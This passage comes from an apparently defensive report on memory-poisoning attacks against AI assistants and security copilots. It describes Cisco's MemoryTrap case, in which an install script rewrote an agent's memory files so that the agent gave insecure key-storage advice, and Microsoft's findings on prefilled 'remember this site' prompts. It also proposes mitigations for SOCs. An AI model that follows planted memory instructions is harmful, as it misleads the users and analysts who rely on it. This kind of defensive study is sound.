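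Copying this design directly would not have exposed the false backup note, because the note would cite the file-server log and the cited line would still contain the words "approved backup" whenever the copilot checked it. The SOC could not have relied on the 28-day limit either, because any successful check could have restarted it.

The method suits software because the facts are about the code itself, whereas a log line only records what somebody claimed. A SOC could address this by requiring any note that claims approval to cite the administrator's list. The copilot would then look for the transfer there, find nothing and discard the note without a reviewer. The check would also catch approvals the administrator later withdrew, which a one-off review would miss. It would not work for notes such as the lesson about disk alerts and the month-end export, because the copilot has no authoritative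 record to check them against.

### MemoryTrap

Idan Habler and Amy Chang of Cisco demonstrated an attack on Claude Code's memory. A user asked the agent to set up an unfamiliar software repository and approved its offer to install the packages the project needed. One package contained an installation script, which ran with the user's permissions and overwrote the agent's memory files for every project on the machine. The script also changed the user's settings so that the planted text would return in later sessions, even after a restart.

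In the version Cisco tested, the software loaded the first 200 lines of these files into the system prompt, which holds the model's basic instructions. Habler and Chang first planted a harmless instruction to begin every reply with a certain phrase, and the agent followed it. They then planted false security guidance and asked where to store a secret key for an outside service. The agent recommended putting it in a source file that the whole team would share, advised against the usual safer methods, and gave no warning.

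Cisco describes a working demonstration but reports no success rate and no use by real attackers. The attacker must already be able to run a script as the user, which is enough to steal files or install other malware. Poisoned memory adds a way to persist that looks like the user's own preferences. The script edited the memory files directly, whereas in most of the experiments described earlier, planted text led the agent to write a bad note.

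Anthropic responded in version 2.1.50 by removing user memories from the system prompt. This lowers the authority of a planted note, but Cisco doesn't report that the change stops a script from writing one. Anthropic told Cisco that it fully trusts the user account on the machine, including any scripts the user runs, and that users are responsible for vetting the packages they install.

A file that only people are supposed to edit belongs in a trusted tier only if other software can't edit it. In the demonstration, the script could change both the memory files and the settings for hooks, the mechanism Anthropic recommends for enforcing limits. A SOC should therefore keep its curated entries and its action gate where the account that runs the agent can't alter them. Cryptographic signatures would also help here, unlike in the backup case, because the attacker changed existing files. They would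 work only if the script couldn't reach the signing key.

One of the Cisco researchers named the vulnerability MemoryTrap in a post for OWASP. Most security copilots run as a vendor's online service and don't keep their memory in plain files on an analyst's laptop, so this route may not exist for them.

### Websites that ask assistants to remember them

Companies are already trying to write to AI assistants' memories for commercial purposes. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) examined links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days. It found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, written to make an assistant remember a company favourably. The links were often behind a "Summarize with AI" button. Clicking one opened the reader's assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the site as a trusted source.

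Every sender was a legitimate business, and freely available software made the buttons easy to add. One security vendor wanted assistants to treat it as an authority on security research. A copilot that stored such a claim might give too much weight to what the vendor says about a threat. Microsoft adds that an assistant that trusts a site might also trust its comment section, where anyone can write.

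The report counts attempts but gives no success rate. Microsoft says results varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours in its own Copilot. The report's examples of serious harm, such as a finance chief who buys from the wrong supplier, are hypothetical. Microsoft sells both an assistant and tools for detecting these links, so it has an interest in showing that the threat is real and that its own product is protected against it.

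The method gets past rules that assign trust by channel, because the pre-filled request arrives as the user's own message even though a marketing department wrote it. Louck's model and Hu and colleagues' design would trust it as much as anything the user typed, but *PerMIT* would not. A SOC whose copilot accepts such links would also need to distinguish pre-filled requests from typed ones, since an attacker could put a link in an email that an analyst opens during an investigation.

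Microsoft's figures probably miss less obvious attempts. All 50 prompts contained a command such as "remember", and the searches Microsoft recommends look for similar words. Those searches might miss a link that supplied a false statement without a command.

### No confirmed case from a security copilot

Neither Cisco nor Microsoft reports a case of a security copilot doing harm because of a stored note, and the other research discussed so far contains no confirmed case. Nobody cited here has systematically searched incident records for one, so a case may have been published elsewhere.

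Such cases might be rare for ordinary reasons. Microsoft's triage agent learns only from analysts, and only about reported emails, which leaves an attacker few chances to plant anything. Many of these products are also new, and attackers may have easier methods.

But cases could also happen without becoming public. A victim would have to discover the missed attack, trace the mistake to a stored note, and then publish the finding. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Habler calls untrusted data that has blended in with trusted data "incredibly hard to trace". Suppose the chances of the three steps are 50%, 20% and 50%. These figures are invented, but they show the size of the problem:

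P(one case becomes public) = 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 5%

P(no public case after 20 incidents) = (1 − 0.05)²⁰ ≈ 36%

Even 20 real incidents would then leave a better than one-in-three chance of hearing about none of them.

Tracing is the easiest step for a SOC to improve. If the software records which stored entries were in the copilot's context whenever it closes an alert, an analyst who finds a false note can list and reopen every alert whose closure may have depended on it. In the backup case, that list would have included the theft alert.
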